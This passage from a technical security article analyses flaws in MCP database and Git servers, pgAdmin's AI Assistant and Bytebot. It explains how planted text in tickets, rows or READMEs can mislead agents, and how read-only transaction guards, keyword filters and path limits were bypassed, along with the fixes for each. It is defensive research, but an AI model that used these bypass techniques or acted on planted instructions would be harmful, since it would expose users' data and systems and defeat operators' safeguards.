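
Trend Micro writes that the server joins unsanitised input into an SQL statement. But according to the server's documentation, reproduced in Glama's *SQLite MCP Server*, its tools for reading data, changing data and creating tables each take a complete SQL query as their only argument. Either the web form's code or a model must therefore have put the customer's text into the INSERT for a new ticket before `write_query` received it.

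With Trend Micro's patch, the server accepts a separate list of values alongside the query and rejects any query that contains a semicolon.

The first change lets callers send the customer's text safely but doesn't require them to. If a web form joins the text into the query, the patched server will still run the result. A model is unlikely to use the new list unless the developer also adds it to the tool's description, which mentions only the query. Like Supabase's `execute_sql`, these tools take the whole query from the caller, so the server has no fixed query structure to protect.

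The semicolon filter targets stacked statements, in which an attacker ends one SQL command with a semicolon and adds another. Trend Micro says that the injected text in its example "closes the first SQL statement" with a fake ticket and creates a new entry, which could mean two commands or one INSERT with two rows. The second reading is much more likely because the normal `execute` method in Python's SQLite driver runs only one statement at a time. The driver's `executescript` method runs several but accepts no parameters, and the patch passes parameters to the server's existing query function, so that function almost certainly uses `execute`.

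If so, the filter repeats a check that Python already performs, and the two-row INSERT passes because it needs no semicolon. The filter would reject many harmless queries, since models often end their SQL with a semicolon. Trend Micro's checklist also suggests setting `isolation_level=None` to help block stacked statements, but that setting controls how the driver handles transactions, not how many statements it runs.

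A better fix is to replace the general tool with a narrow one. The shop could offer a tool that takes only the customer's text and files a ticket using the safe INSERT from the earlier example. The caller then couldn't choose the query or the status. *mcp-sqlite*, an independent server, lets developers define fixed queries and turns each into its own tool. It also offers a tool that runs any SQL, so developers who want this protection have to keep that tool away from the agent.

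In a fixed query, a parameter can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column. If the caller needs to choose a table, the code should check the name against a list of permitted ones, as Trend Micro and PAIML's teaching page *SQL Safety and Injection Prevention* both recommend.

Some agents need to write their own queries, for instance to answer unanticipated questions about sales figures, so the database has to limit what those queries can do. This is harder in SQLite than in Postgres, because SQLite has no user accounts, and a program that can open the file can normally read all of it. A server can still open the file in read-only mode, as Glama's *sqlite mcp* describes for another server, so that SQLite rejects any change. It can also register a function that SQLite calls before it lets a query use a table or column. As with Supabase's read-only mode, the agent could still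 read a planted ticket and act on it through its other tools.

### Can a tool built to run SQL have an SQL injection bug?

SQL injection by definition involves input meant as a value, but the input to `write_query` is meant to be a command. A caller who sends it an INSERT gets the documented behavior, even if the new row is unwelcome. By that reasoning, the injection bug in the ticket example is in whichever program joined the customer's text into the query.

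A tool's documentation can still set limits when the tool's input is SQL. The documentation says that `write_query` runs INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE commands, but the code blocked only SELECT. In April 2025, two months before Trend Micro's report, eilonc-dev (2025) proposed in *Fix* that the server accept only the three documented commands, since it would otherwise run others, such as DROP, which deletes a whole table. One of the project's maintainers labelled the proposal as a bug. So a tool that takes whole queries can have a security bug, although "missing restriction" describes this one better than "injection". The proposed change would not have stopped the planted ticket, because the command that creates it is an INSERT.

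The server does contain an SQL injection bug in the strict sense, in its `describe-table` tool, which takes only a table name and returns the table's columns. *MCP database servers’ “read-only mode” is a string check* shows that the code joins this name into a fixed command, which fits the definition because the input is meant to be only a name. The article says that the flaw lets an attacker run arbitrary SQL, but that is probably an exaggeration, since Python runs only one statement per call. An attacker who can call `describe-table` can usually call `write_query` too, so they rarely need the bug. It would matter more to a user who had disabled the writing tools, or who approves harmless-looking calls automatically. The fix is also simple. SQLite's commands for inspecting tables can be used inside an ordinary SELECT, where the table name can be a parameter.

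*Stars Don't Save You*, a later survey of MCP servers by Trend Micro's TrendAI, labels some security issues "vulnerable by design" and others simply "vulnerability". A tool that runs any query its caller sends seems to belong under the first label, while `describe-table` belongs under the second. The distinction would have helped here, because a developer who believes the ticket attack exploits a bug in the server may apply the quick patch and assume the problem is fixed.

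### An archived demonstration with many users

Trend Micro reported its finding to Anthropic on June 11, 2025. Anthropic had archived the server thirteen days earlier. It replied that the report was "out of scope" because the code was an archived demonstration, and it did not plan to release a patch.

This was consistent with what Anthropic had told developers. Anthropic's *Security Policy* for its example servers describes them as educational and "not as production-ready solutions", and offers no rewards for finding flaws in them. Glama's *MCP-Brave-Search* reproduces the notice on the archive of 14 servers, including the SQLite one. Under that notice, Anthropic promises no security fixes and people use the code at their own risk. Trend Micro acknowledges that Anthropic clearly labelled the server as an example, but objects that people had forked or copied the code more than 5,000 times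 and that many of those copies probably run in real products.

The number of forks is a poor measure of how many people use the SQLite server. A fork on GitHub copies a whole repository, and this one also contained servers for Slack, Google Maps and other services, so somebody who wanted only the Slack server would have copied the SQLite code too. The count also excludes everyone who installed the SQLite server as a package without forking the repository.

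Downloads are better evidence, though automated systems that install the same package repeatedly can inflate them. DepScope, a site that rates software packages, showed 8,890 downloads a week on its *mcp-server-sqlite* page in spring 2026, about a year after the last release. (Anthropic's archived Postgres server had 21,000 a week in August 2025, according to Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025).) The SQLite package's official page, PyPI's *SQLite MCP Server*, says that the maintainers have archived it and that no new releases are expected, but people can still install it. DepScope listed no known vulnerabilities and rated the package "safe to use", so a developer who checked there would not have learned of Trend Micro's report.

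There seems to be no count of how many copies have been repaired, but at least one has. In September 2025, *SQLite MCP Server (Upgraded)* (2025) announced support for parameters and a set of tests for SQL injection, citing news reports about the original. Other projects still depend on Anthropic's version. AgentSUMO's *SQLite MCP Server*, part of the documentation for a system that answers questions about simulation results, links to the archived code and states that Anthropic maintains it. An outsider probably has few ways to get text into a database of simulation results, so the danger there is small, but anyone who relies on that page will expect fixes that Anthropic has said it won't provide.

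## Postgres, Apache Doris and Apache Pinot: query checks that could be bypassed

When an agent writes its own database queries, developers usually restrict what it can run, using a database setting that blocks writes or a check on the text of the query. In 2025 and 2026, researchers bypassed such restrictions in about a dozen database tools.

### A transaction that the caller could close

Anthropic's example server for Postgres had one tool, `query`, which accepted any SQL and was supposed to run it read-only. The server ran each query inside a transaction, a group of statements that the database either saves together (`COMMIT`) or undoes together (`ROLLBACK`). It opened the transaction in read-only mode, which makes Postgres reject writes until the transaction ends, and rolled it back after the query.

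This works if the caller sends one statement. But unlike the Python driver behind the SQLite server, this server's JavaScript driver accepts stacked statements, meaning several in one string. Datadog Security Labs found that a caller could therefore end the transaction early. Suppose the furniture shop's agent submits a `COMMIT` together with a command that adds a harmless line to a table of notes. Postgres receives four statements:

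| Written by | Statement | What Postgres does |
|---|---|---|
| Server | `BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY` | Opens a transaction that refuses writes |
| Caller | `COMMIT` | Ends that transaction |
| Caller | `INSERT INTO notes (body) VALUES ('hello')` | Adds the row and saves it |
| Server | `ROLLBACK` | Warns that there is no transaction to undo |

Postgres would have rejected the INSERT if the caller had sent it alone. Datadog calls the flaw SQL injection. That label fits better here than it did for the SQLite server's `write_query`, because the developers expected the query to stay inside their transaction, but the caller's text changed the effect of the commands around it.

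In Datadog's example, the attacker is a chatbot user who asks the agent to run a query exactly as given. Hostile text in a database row could also lead an agent to write the same query.

### Why a weak account was not enough

Datadog recommends that the server use an account with few permissions. This would stop the write, because Postgres rejects inserts from an account without the right to add rows, whether or not a read-only transaction is open.

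It would not stop callers from interfering with each other. Opening a database connection takes time, so the server kept a pool of open connections to reuse. By default, a connection stayed in the pool until it had been idle for ten seconds, and it kept its settings from one call to the next. Any account can change certain settings on its own connection, including how long a query may run. A caller who ended the transaction and then set that limit to one millisecond would make almost every later query on that connection fail. An employee who asked about order 1182 might get a timeout error because a stranger had changed the limit a few seconds earlier.

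One of the two changes in Datadog's patch is to send the query as a prepared statement. Postgres parses a prepared statement before running it and allows only one statement in it, so if the caller submits a COMMIT and an INSERT together, Postgres rejects the whole string. Parameterised queries commonly use the same mechanism, but this patch has no values to protect and needs only the one-statement rule. Because the caller can't end the transaction and then run something else, the server's ROLLBACK also undoes any change to the connection's settings.

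The patch also closes the connection after each call instead of returning it to the pool. This removes anything a rollback leaves behind, such as certain locks, but every call has to open a new connection.

Some interference remains possible even with the patch. The server sets no time limit on queries, so a slow one can occupy a connection for an hour. A single SELECT can also call a function that disconnects another user. Yaw Labs, which makes a competing server, warns in the documentation reproduced on Socket's *@yawlabs/postgres-mcp* that a read-only transaction doesn't block such functions, because they don't act on the tables. It adds that calling them requires a special privilege, but Postgres lets any ordinary account end other connections made by the same account, so people who share the server's account can still disconnect each other.

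### Fixed in the code but not in the package

Anthropic released the Postgres server with the flaw in it on November 19, 2024. A researcher reported it eight days later through HackerOne, a service that passes such reports to companies. Datadog found the flaw independently and reported it on April 1, 2025, with a patch. On April 9, Datadog sent the patch to Zed Industries, a code editor company that maintained its own copy of the server. Zed released a fixed version the same day.

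Anthropic fixed its code on May 29 and archived the server that day. It never published the fixed version on npm, the JavaScript package registry, so anyone who installs the original package gets the flaw.

Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server is still widely downloaded. Datadog counted 21,000 downloads a week in August 2025, and Socket's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres* reported 61,057 a week by spring 2026. Pauly's *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs* reported 312,391 in the latest month, up from 100,059 in November 2025. Pauly sells a rival product, but his figure is believable because it works out at about 73,000 a week, close to Socket's. He acknowledges that some of the installs come from automated builds and demos.

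Pauly thinks people miss the warning because it is on GitHub, while the install command still works. His article also suggests that the flaw itself is not widely known. He writes that the read-only transaction stops writes, "so the agent can't DROP TABLE", although Datadog had already published a demonstration that deleted every table in a test database.

### The same hole in pgAdmin

Node.js Security's *SQL Injection and Bypassing "Read-Only" Mode in Xata's MCP Server* describes the same mistake in nearly identical code, in a server from the database company Xata. The maintainers responded by deleting it.

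The flaw reappeared in 2026 in pgAdmin, a popular program for managing Postgres databases. Its AI Assistant is a built-in agent rather than an MCP server, but it wrapped the model's queries in the same kind of transaction. According to *CVE-2026-12045 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, an attacker needed only to write text somewhere the assistant might read, such as a table row or a comment. That text could lead the model to write a query that ended the transaction. Many pgAdmin users are administrators, and with an administrator's account the attacker could then run programs on the database's machine.

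MITRE's *CVE-2026-12045* (2026), a record in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, attributes part of the severity to "the confused-deputy pattern", because the attacker isn't the person using the assistant. It includes a June 2026 assessment that found no exploitation.

Version 9.16 of pgAdmin added a check that used sqlparse, a Python library, to confirm that the query was a single statement starting with one of six permitted words, such as SELECT. Six weeks later, NVD's *CVE-2026-17351 Detail* described a way to bypass it. Under Postgres's default settings, a backslash is an ordinary character, so a quotation mark after it ends the text value. But sqlparse treats the pair as a quotation mark inside the value. An attacker could therefore write a query that sqlparse would parse as one SELECT but Postgres would run as four statements.

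The developers then tried a prepared statement, but their first version had no effect. The database driver ignores a request to prepare a statement if a certain connection setting is blank, and pgAdmin leaves it blank by default. The driver raised no error and still sent the query in a way that allowed several statements. Version 9.17 gives the setting a value on the assistant's own connection, and Postgres rejected the attack in a test on a live database. The pgAdmin release notes describe the June repair as "an incomplete fix."

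The final fix is stronger than the June check because Postgres itself counts the statements. An attacker can bypass a separate checker by finding a single case where it interprets a quotation mark or comment differently from the database.

### Doris checked the query but not the database name

Apache Doris is a database for analysing large amounts of data, often for dashboards and reports. Its MCP server had far more security code than Anthropic's example. Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, says the server verified each caller's token, assigned one of four clearance levels from "Public" to "Secret", and ran each query through a validator.

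The function that ran queries took five arguments: the query, a database name, a catalogue name, a row limit and a timeout. The validator examined the query, but nothing examined the database name, which the server placed in front of the query to make the final command. In simplified form:

```python
validate(query)                          # checks the query
run(choose_database(db_name) + query)    # runs the name as well
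```

A name like `shop` is harmless, but an attacker could supply SQL as the name, and the server would run it along with the approved query. The validator also checked only the first part of a query. Akamai concluded that an attacker with access to a connected client could run any command on the Doris database.

The server should check the database name against a list of permitted names, as with table names in SQLite. It could also set the database when it opens the connection, which keeps the name out of the command.

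Akamai contacted Apache on November 27, 2025, and Apache issued a patch on December 30. NVD's *CVE-2025-66335 Detail* (2026) lists every version before 0.6.1 as affected and describes the flaw as allowing "execution of unintended SQL statements". In OSV, an open database of software flaws, *CVE-2025-66335* (2026) gives a score of 5.3 on CVSS, the standard severity scale from 0 to 10. That score is based on a small loss of confidentiality and no change to any data, which seems inconsistent with Akamai's finding. An attacker who can run any command can also change data if the server's account can write, so 5.3 looks too low.

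The same release fixed another way to reach data without going through the validator. Kirs (2026) reported in *CVE-2025-66336* that a query for metadata (information about the tables rather than their contents) included the database name without checking it. The server ran this query without the caller's authorization details, so callers could see metadata from databases they weren't permitted to access. An earlier release, 0.6.0, had fixed a flaw that let read-only accounts change data, according to Apache's *CVE-2025-58337*.

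### Pinot accepted anything that began with SELECT

Apache Pinot is a database for fast queries on constantly changing data, such as records of what users do on a website. StarTree wrote Pinot's MCP server. Akamai found that the server checked only whether a query began with SELECT.

The word SELECT doesn't show which table a query will read. In the furniture shop, a query for delivery dates and a query for password-reset codes both begin with it. The check also ignores any functions the query calls, which matters a great deal in Postgres. Node.js Security's *How to Bypass Access Control in PostgreSQL in Simple PSQL MCP Server* describes the same check in an educational project. There, a SELECT could disconnect other users or show the text of queries they were running, which might contain private data. The check also rejects many useful read-only queries because they begin with WITH.

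The Pinot flaw has the maximum CVSS score of 10.0, mainly because the server didn't require callers to log in. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-410* (2026) traces the problem to the server's default settings. The server accepted connections from any network that could reach its machine, left authentication off and used its own Pinot credentials for every call. An attacker on the network could therefore call the tools directly with the server's privileges, without having to mislead a model.

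Akamai warns of "a full remote takeover of the database". That danger comes from the server's tools for creating or changing table structures and configurations. Without authentication, a stranger could call these too, within the permissions of the server's account. The SELECT check alone would not explain the warning, since a SELECT in Pinot mostly reads data.

Akamai and OSV list different affected versions. StarTree added a login option in October 2025, two weeks after Akamai contacted it, and Akamai lists only versions up to 1.1.0. But the login was off by default, so OSV lists every version up to 3.0.1. OSV's list is the safer guide, because someone who upgraded to version 2 and kept the default settings was still exposed.

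StarTree changed the defaults in version 3.1.0, released on May 25, 2026, two days after an independent researcher reported them. By default, the server now accepts connections only from its own machine, and it can't be opened to a network without requiring a login. StarTree also replaced the check for SELECT with a parser that accepts only a single read-only statement. The parser has to interpret queries the same way Pinot does, so pgAdmin's experience is a reason for some caution.

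### Akamai's review and Alibaba's refusal

Akamai found the Doris and Pinot flaws while reviewing about 300 official MCP servers. It built an AI-supported tool to examine how each server authenticated callers, what its tools could do and how it passed commands to its back end. Akamai calls the servers in its report "representative samples of a broader problem", which they may be, but it names only three and doesn't say how many others had flaws. The review is therefore weak evidence of how common such bugs are, though it does show that an official server from a well-known database project can have elementary bugs.

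The other server in the report works with Alibaba's RDS, a service that manages databases for customers. One of its components helps a model find the right table by searching stored table descriptions for those closest to the question. Akamai found that anyone who could reach this component over a network could use it without logging in. Akamai contacted Alibaba on November 17, 2025. Eight days later, Alibaba classed the issue as "not applicable" for a fix and did not change the code. Akamai then reported it to the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and vendors handle disclosures.

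Alibaba's decision is understandable because the tool returns the names and structures of tables, which are usually less sensitive than the rows. But it is harder to defend because an attacker can use that information to work out where to look. In the Supabase demonstration, the agent looked up the database's structure before it copied the keys. Requiring a login would also have been a modest change.

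In July 2026, Alibaba acknowledged a problem by issuing a CVE entry for the server's default setting, which accepts connections from all networks. OSV's *CVE-2026-9680* (2026) gives it a score of 5.8. GCVE (2026) lists versions 1.8.0 to 3.1.2 as affected and records no known exploitation. Operators can protect themselves by restricting the server to their own machine or a private network.

### Lists of forbidden words

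Some servers check each query against a list of commands that could change data. Amazon Web Services (AWS) did this in its Postgres MCP server, and acknowledges in *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) that the list was incomplete. One gap, explained in HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, was that the check looked for "set" as a separate word, so it blocked the `SET` command, which changes a setting, but missed `set_config`, a function that does the same thing.

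HOL writes that an attacker could use this to defeat row-level security, but that is doubtful because when an ordinary account switches off the setting, Postgres returns an error for the affected queries instead of the hidden rows. Other gaps were worse. The list missed functions that open network connections from the database, which an attacker could use for SSRF or to send data out. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) adds that a query could run operating-system commands in the default read-only mode if the server's account had administrator-level permissions. AWS fixed both flaws in version 1.1.7.

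Sawicki's *CVE-2026-48774* reports a similar weakness in ProxySQL, which sits between applications and their databases. Its `run_sql_readonly` tool checked the query against a weak list of forbidden words, then sent it over a MySQL connection with stacked statements enabled. A caller could add a write after a harmless SELECT.

The MCP server for Neo4j, a graph database with its own query language, failed in much the same way. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-35402*, the server's check looked for patterns that indicate a write but overlooked procedures, stored routines that a query can call. Some procedures change data and others send web requests.

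Severity scores for these bypasses of read-only modes range from 2.3 for Neo4j in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2626* (2026) to 9.4 for pgAdmin, with a server by ExecuteAutomation at 8.1 in OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025). Much of the difference comes from assumptions about the account the tool uses and how an attacker would reach it. According to MITRE's record, a lower score for pgAdmin would be defensible, partly because a model won't follow the planted text every time.

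### What a bypass adds

A read-only guard limits what an agent can change, but the agent can still read everything the account can read. Suppose the furniture shop's account can read and write all 40 tables, and the agent's query tool has a read-only guard. A misled agent can still read the password-reset codes, even if the guard works perfectly. The table below shows what changes if an attacker gets past the guard, and what an account with fewer permissions would prevent.

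| What a misled agent can do through the database | Guard works | Guard bypassed | Guard bypassed, account can only read 3 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read private data | 40 tables | 40 tables | 3 tables |
| Change or delete rows | No | Yes | No |
| Copy data into a table the attacker can see | No | Yes | No |
| Disrupt other users | With slow queries | Also by changing shared connections | Also by changing shared connections |

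An attacker can complete a theft by copying data, as in the Supabase demonstration. Read-only mode blocks that route unless the attacker can bypass the mode. A database function that makes network requests can also send data out, even if the agent has no email or web tool.

Some guards are meant to do more than block writes. Postgres MCP Pro, an independent server, has a restricted mode that limits which functions a query may use. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* reports that an attacker can bypass this mode to read files on the database's machine, and scores the flaw at 9.2. Such files can contain passwords or other data that no table holds. On December 2, 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) listed no fixed version and no known exploitation. Until there is a fix, operators can use a Postgres account that lacks permission to read the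 machine's files, as ordinary accounts do by default.

AWS gives similar advice for its own servers. Its *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), about a flaw in its MySQL server, calls read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and says the real limit is the database user's permissions. OSV's *CVE-2026-48774* (2026) likewise recommends read-only database users for ProxySQL. For its Postgres server, AWS suggests granting the agent's database account only the right to connect and to read the parts of the database the agent needs. It also suggests making the account's transactions read-only by default, but a caller who can send arbitrary SQL may be able to change that default, so the account's permissions matter more.

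Yaw Labs recommends a Postgres account with the built-in role `pg_read_all_data`, which lets the account read every table but not change them. In the furniture shop, a misled agent could still read all 40 tables, so the shop should grant the account access only to the three its tool needs.

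## Anthropic's Git server: command arguments that reach beyond the repository

An MCP server that runs on a user's machine normally uses that user's operating-system account, which makes it harder to limit what the account can do. If the server is supposed to work in only one folder, its own code usually has to enforce that limit, and in 2025 the code of Anthropic's Git server did not.

Most developers use Git to record the history of their code. Git keeps each project in a repository, a folder whose hidden `.git` subfolder holds earlier versions and settings. Anthropic's server, mcp-server-git, lets an agent inspect changes, save them and switch between branches, which are parallel versions of a project. Anthropic still maintains this server, unlike its SQLite and Postgres examples. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, a report from Cyata, which sells security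 products for agents, describes three flaws in the server. An attacker could reach all three through text the agent reads, such as a project's README file.

### A folder limit that nothing enforced

Suppose the furniture shop's web developer starts the server with its `--repository` option set to `/work/website`. The model fills in a `repo_path` argument in each tool call. The server opened whatever repository `repo_path` named without checking it against the developer's setting, a flaw tracked as CVE-2025-68145. On its own, this flaw let a misled agent read or alter any other repository the developer could open, such as a private project in `/work/payroll`. It did not expose ordinary folders, because most of the server's tools need an existing repository.

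The exception was `git_init`, which creates a repository and accepted any folder the user's account could write to (CVE-2025-68143). This does little harm alone, since it only adds an empty history in a hidden subfolder, but the server's other tools will then work on that folder. Cyata's example is the folder that holds a user's SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines. A misled agent could turn that folder into a repository and then use ordinary Git tools to bring the keys into the model's prompt.

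Cyata also found a way to make files disappear from such a folder. When a user switches from a branch that contains a file to one that doesn't, Git removes the file from the folder. This is normal in a project, but a user who doesn't know about the repository won't expect it. The user could recover the file, because Git keeps a copy in the repository's history.

Cyata reported the missing path checks to Anthropic through HackerOne on June 24, 2025. The next day the report was marked "informative", HackerOne's label for useful information that needs no immediate action. Cyata then looked for a bug with a more direct effect.

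### An option in place of a branch name

The server's `git_diff` tool compares the current files with another version of the project. Its `target` argument should name a branch or a commit (a saved version), but the server passed it to Git without checking it. Like most command-line programs, Git treats an argument that starts with a dash as an option. One of its options writes the comparison to a file instead of returning it, overwriting anything already there.

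A misled agent could therefore supply that option as the `target` and choose which file to overwrite. The comparison is usually empty, so the file ends up empty. Cyata calls this deletion, although the file still exists. MITRE's record of this flaw, CVE-2025-68144, also covers the tool that switches branches.

By itself, this flaw let an attacker overwrite any file the user's account could change. Enforcing the `--repository` limit would not have prevented it, because an attacker could set `repo_path` to the permitted repository and use `target` to specify a file outside it.

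### Why avoiding the shell was not enough

The flaw in `git_diff` is argument injection, which is easy to confuse with command injection. The two differ in which program interprets the attacker's text, and the usual fix for command injection doesn't work on argument injection.

A shell is a program that reads a line of text and runs the commands in it. It gives special meaning to some punctuation, such as a semicolon, which ends one command and starts another. Here are two ways for Python code to run Git:

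```python
# A shell reads the whole line and splits it up
subprocess.run(f"git diff {target}", shell=True)

# No shell: Git receives a list of separate arguments
subprocess.run(["git", "diff", target])
```

Three harmless values show what each line does:

| Value of `target` | With a shell | Without a shell |
|---|---|---|
| `main` | Git compares the files with the branch `main` | The same |
| `main; date` | Git makes the comparison, then the shell runs `date` and prints the time | Git looks for something called "main; date" and reports an error |
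| `--stat` | Git prints a short summary of changes | The same |

Passing the arguments as a list prevents the command injection in the second value but not the argument injection in the third, because Git itself interprets `--stat` as an option. Anthropic's server already used this safer method, since it ran Git through GitPython, a library that doesn't use a shell by default.

The argument list, like a parameterised query, keeps each value separate from the text around it. But an argument, unlike a SQL parameter, can be an option as well as a value, and the program that receives it infers which from the first character. Many programs treat a bare double dash as the end of the options, which works for file names. It doesn't work for branch names in `git diff`, because Git treats anything after the double dash as a file name. Git has a separate marker, `--end-of-options`, for this situation.

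### Adding a server that writes files

Cyata's second report, on July 6, covered `git_diff` and a way to run code. Running code required another tool that could write files, such as Anthropic's filesystem server or the built-in agent of a code editor like Cursor.

Git reads settings from a file in each repository's `.git` folder. Some settings specify commands for Git to run, such as one that converts a file to a standard format before Git stores it, so anyone who can write those settings can choose the commands. The Git server had no tool for writing them, and the filesystem server could write files but not run anything. With both installed, a misled agent could write the setting through the filesystem server and then make an ordinary `git_add` call through the Git server. Git would then run the attacker's command with all the permissions of the user's account.

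Cyata had first considered Git's hooks, which are scripts that run at set moments, such as just before Git saves a commit. That failed because neither kind of file-writing tool could mark a file as executable, which Git requires for hooks but not for commands named in the settings.

This is the danger Willison sees in mixing tools from different sources, though here both servers came from Anthropic. The filesystem server handles Git's settings file like any other text file. Blocking writes to that file would help, but Hardy's objection to protecting BILL by name also applies here, because other programs keep commands in text files and somebody would have to maintain a list of those files.

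In Cyata's chain, `git_init` created a repository in a folder where the file-writing tool was allowed to write. An existing repository in such a folder would also have worked, and a developer who wants help with a project will naturally give both tools access to it. Removing `git_init` therefore makes the attack harder, but an attacker can still combine the two tools. Cyata notes that some of the ways to write files have become more restricted since its research, and it advises users to review which servers they run together.

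Cyata also writes that the flaws "work on any configuration out of the box". That is fair for reading and emptying files but an overstatement for code execution, which needed the second tool, although most coding setups have one.

### What a leak would still need

According to Cyata, an attacker could use the flaws to read files into the model's context, with "no direct exfiltration". The contents of a private key, for example, would enter the prompt and reach the company that runs the model, but the attacker would not see them. The tools listed on PyPI's *mcp-server-git* page all work on local repositories, and none uploads or downloads anything.

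In terms of Willison's trifecta, the Git server supplied the private data and a README could supply the hostile text, but the attacker still needed a way to send the data out. Another tool might do this by sending an email, requesting a web page or commenting on a public issue. Many coding agents have at least one such tool, so "no direct exfiltration" would have given their users little protection.

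The user can also publish a private file without knowing it. Developers regularly push their commits (upload them to a host such as GitHub). If a misled agent had added a private file to a commit, the developer's next push to a public repository would have published it. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-27735* describes this risk for a later flaw in the same server, whose `git_add` tool accepted files from outside the repository. A developer who looked through the commit first would probably notice an unfamiliar file, but when an agent writes most of the code, developers often don't read its commits closely.

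An attacker who can execute code doesn't need a separate way to get data out, because a command running under the user's account can normally send files over the internet.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic reopened Cyata's report on July 24 and accepted it on September 10. Version 2025.9.25 removed `git_init` because the server is meant for existing repositories. This was a good decision, since developers rarely need to create a repository and can do so with one short command.

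The other two fixes came in December. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) and Cyata both give the repaired version as 2025.12.18, which is the version to look for. MITRE gives 2025.12.17, but it published the record before the release.

For the `--repository` limit, the server now works out the real location of both the permitted folder and the requested one, and refuses the call unless the second lies inside the first. In simplified form:

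```python
allowed = Path(configured_repository).resolve()
requested = Path(repo_path).resolve()
if not requested.is_relative_to(allowed):
    raise ValueError("Outside the permitted repository")
```

The `resolve` step matters because comparing paths as plain text would miss some that lead outside the permitted folder. Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so `/work/website/../payroll` starts with the permitted folder but leads to `/work/payroll`. A symbolic link, a file that points to a different location, can also lead outside the folder and is harder to spot.

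For `git_diff` and the branch-switching tool, the server rejects any value that begins with a dash, then checks that the value refers to a real version of the project. The first check rarely affects legitimate use, because Git doesn't allow branch names that start with a dash. The second limits the argument to names that already exist in the repository, so it works much like a list of permitted table names.

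These checks did not cover the list of files in `git_add`. MITRE's *mcp-server-git* (2026) recorded that flaw in February 2026, and version 2026.1.14 fixed it. The server previously used a GitPython function that didn't check whether a relative path led out of the repository. It now calls the Git program, so the program that acts on the path also checks it, as in pgAdmin's final repair.

The path check depends on the `--repository` option, which sets the permitted folder. Some of the sample settings on PyPI, including one for the code editor VS Code, start the server without this option, so there is no permitted folder to compare paths against.

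Users can set a firmer limit by running the server in a Docker container, an isolated environment that can access only the host folders they share with it. PyPI's Docker example for VS Code shares just the open project, which would have confined all three flaws Cyata found to that folder. The example for Claude Desktop shares the user's whole home folder, with a note to replace it with the path the tool should reach, and a user who skips the note gains little protection. Even sharing only the project leaves its Git settings exposed. An attacker could plant a command there that the developer's copy of Git could later run outside the container.

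### A score of 6.4 or 9.1

The severity scores for these flaws vary so much that the same bug could look like a moderate problem or an emergency. GitHub assigned the CVE numbers and supplied the catalogue's scores, using CVSS version 4.0. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) later scored the flaws under version 3.1.

| Flaw | Catalogue score (CVSS 4.0) | NVD score (CVSS 3.1) |
|---|---|---|
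| `git_init` works on any folder (CVE-2025-68143) | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Options reach the Git program (CVE-2025-68144) | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Repository limit not enforced (CVE-2025-68145) | 6.4 | 9.1 |

Part of the gap comes from how each version counts harm. Version 4.0 separates harm to the flawed program from harm to other systems. GitHub put all of the harm in the second group, presumably because the files belong to the user's machine and not to the server, and this lowers the score. NVD counted all of it as harm to the flawed program.

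The unenforced limit's 9.1 score also reflects NVD's answer on user interaction. GCVE (2025), a database that shows both assessments side by side, lists that answer as "none" for the unenforced limit and "required" for `git_init`, yet both attacks arrive through text that an agent reads while working for somebody. If NVD had answered "required" for both, the formula would give the unenforced limit 8.1. Instead, the unenforced limit, which reaches only existing repositories, outranks `git_init`, which opens any folder, and that is the wrong order. The Hacker News, a security news site, also swaps the catalogue scores of CVE-2025-68144 and CVE-2025-68145.

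CVSS measures how bad an attack would be, not how likely it is. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the three flaws when it assessed them the day after publication, but an assessment that early is weak evidence of how likely attacks are. A separate model, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. GCVE's EPSS figures for October 2026 are about 8% for `git_init` and 7% for the unenforced limit.

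### Bytebot and the path that became a command

Bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop computer inside a Docker container, has the older kind of bug, command injection. About 11,000 people have starred it on GitHub. Sun, Kang and colleagues found the flaw while scanning published MCP servers (*VIPER-MCP*, 2026).

Bytebot's `computer_write_file` tool takes a file's contents and the path to write them to. The code inserts the path into a shell command and runs that command with `sudo`, as root, with full control of the system. It doesn't check the path or escape its special characters, so an attacker can put shell syntax in the path to add their own command, which the shell will also run as root.

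An attacker who takes over Bytebot's container has root access and controls everything in it, including any website the agent has logged in to, but does not automatically reach the user's own files. Code that ran through the Git server had only an ordinary user's rights, but those rights applied to the developer's real machine. Bytebot's tools are also made to control a desktop, so a misled agent may be able to open a terminal and type commands without any bug. The flaw adds root access through a single call that looks like saving a file.

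Command injection may be harder to deliver through a model than argument injection. Sun and colleagues found that models often tidy up strange arguments before sending them. In an attack on a different server, the model kept escaping the quotation marks that the injection relied on, and the researchers' system needed several rounds of rewording before the model passed the text on unchanged. A Git option looks like something a developer would type, so a model is probably less likely to alter it.

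Sun and colleagues rate argument lists as the strongest fix they saw in published servers, because a list removes the place where injection happens. This is true of shell injection, but `git_diff` shows that a list doesn't make the arguments themselves safe. Bytebot could avoid the shell by saving files with its programming language's own functions, but it would still need to check the path. A tool that writes as root can overwrite any file in the container, including files that the system later runs as programs.

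There is no sign of a fix. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-30631* (2026) scores the flaw 9.8 and lists no solution or workaround. OSV's *CVE-2026-30631* (2026) lists a fixed version, but it is the version the CVE describes as vulnerable, so the entry is almost certainly an error. Until a fix is released, people who run Bytebot should keep its server off any network that strangers can reach, share no folders with the container and avoid logging it in to important accounts.

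## Azure and other cloud servers: requests that expose the server's own token

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) lets an attacker choose where a server sends a request, much as the flaws in Anthropic's Git server let an attacker choose which files it touched. On a cloud platform, that request can expose the token the server uses to log in to its back end, which the attacker can then use without the agent or its tools.

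### A request from inside the network

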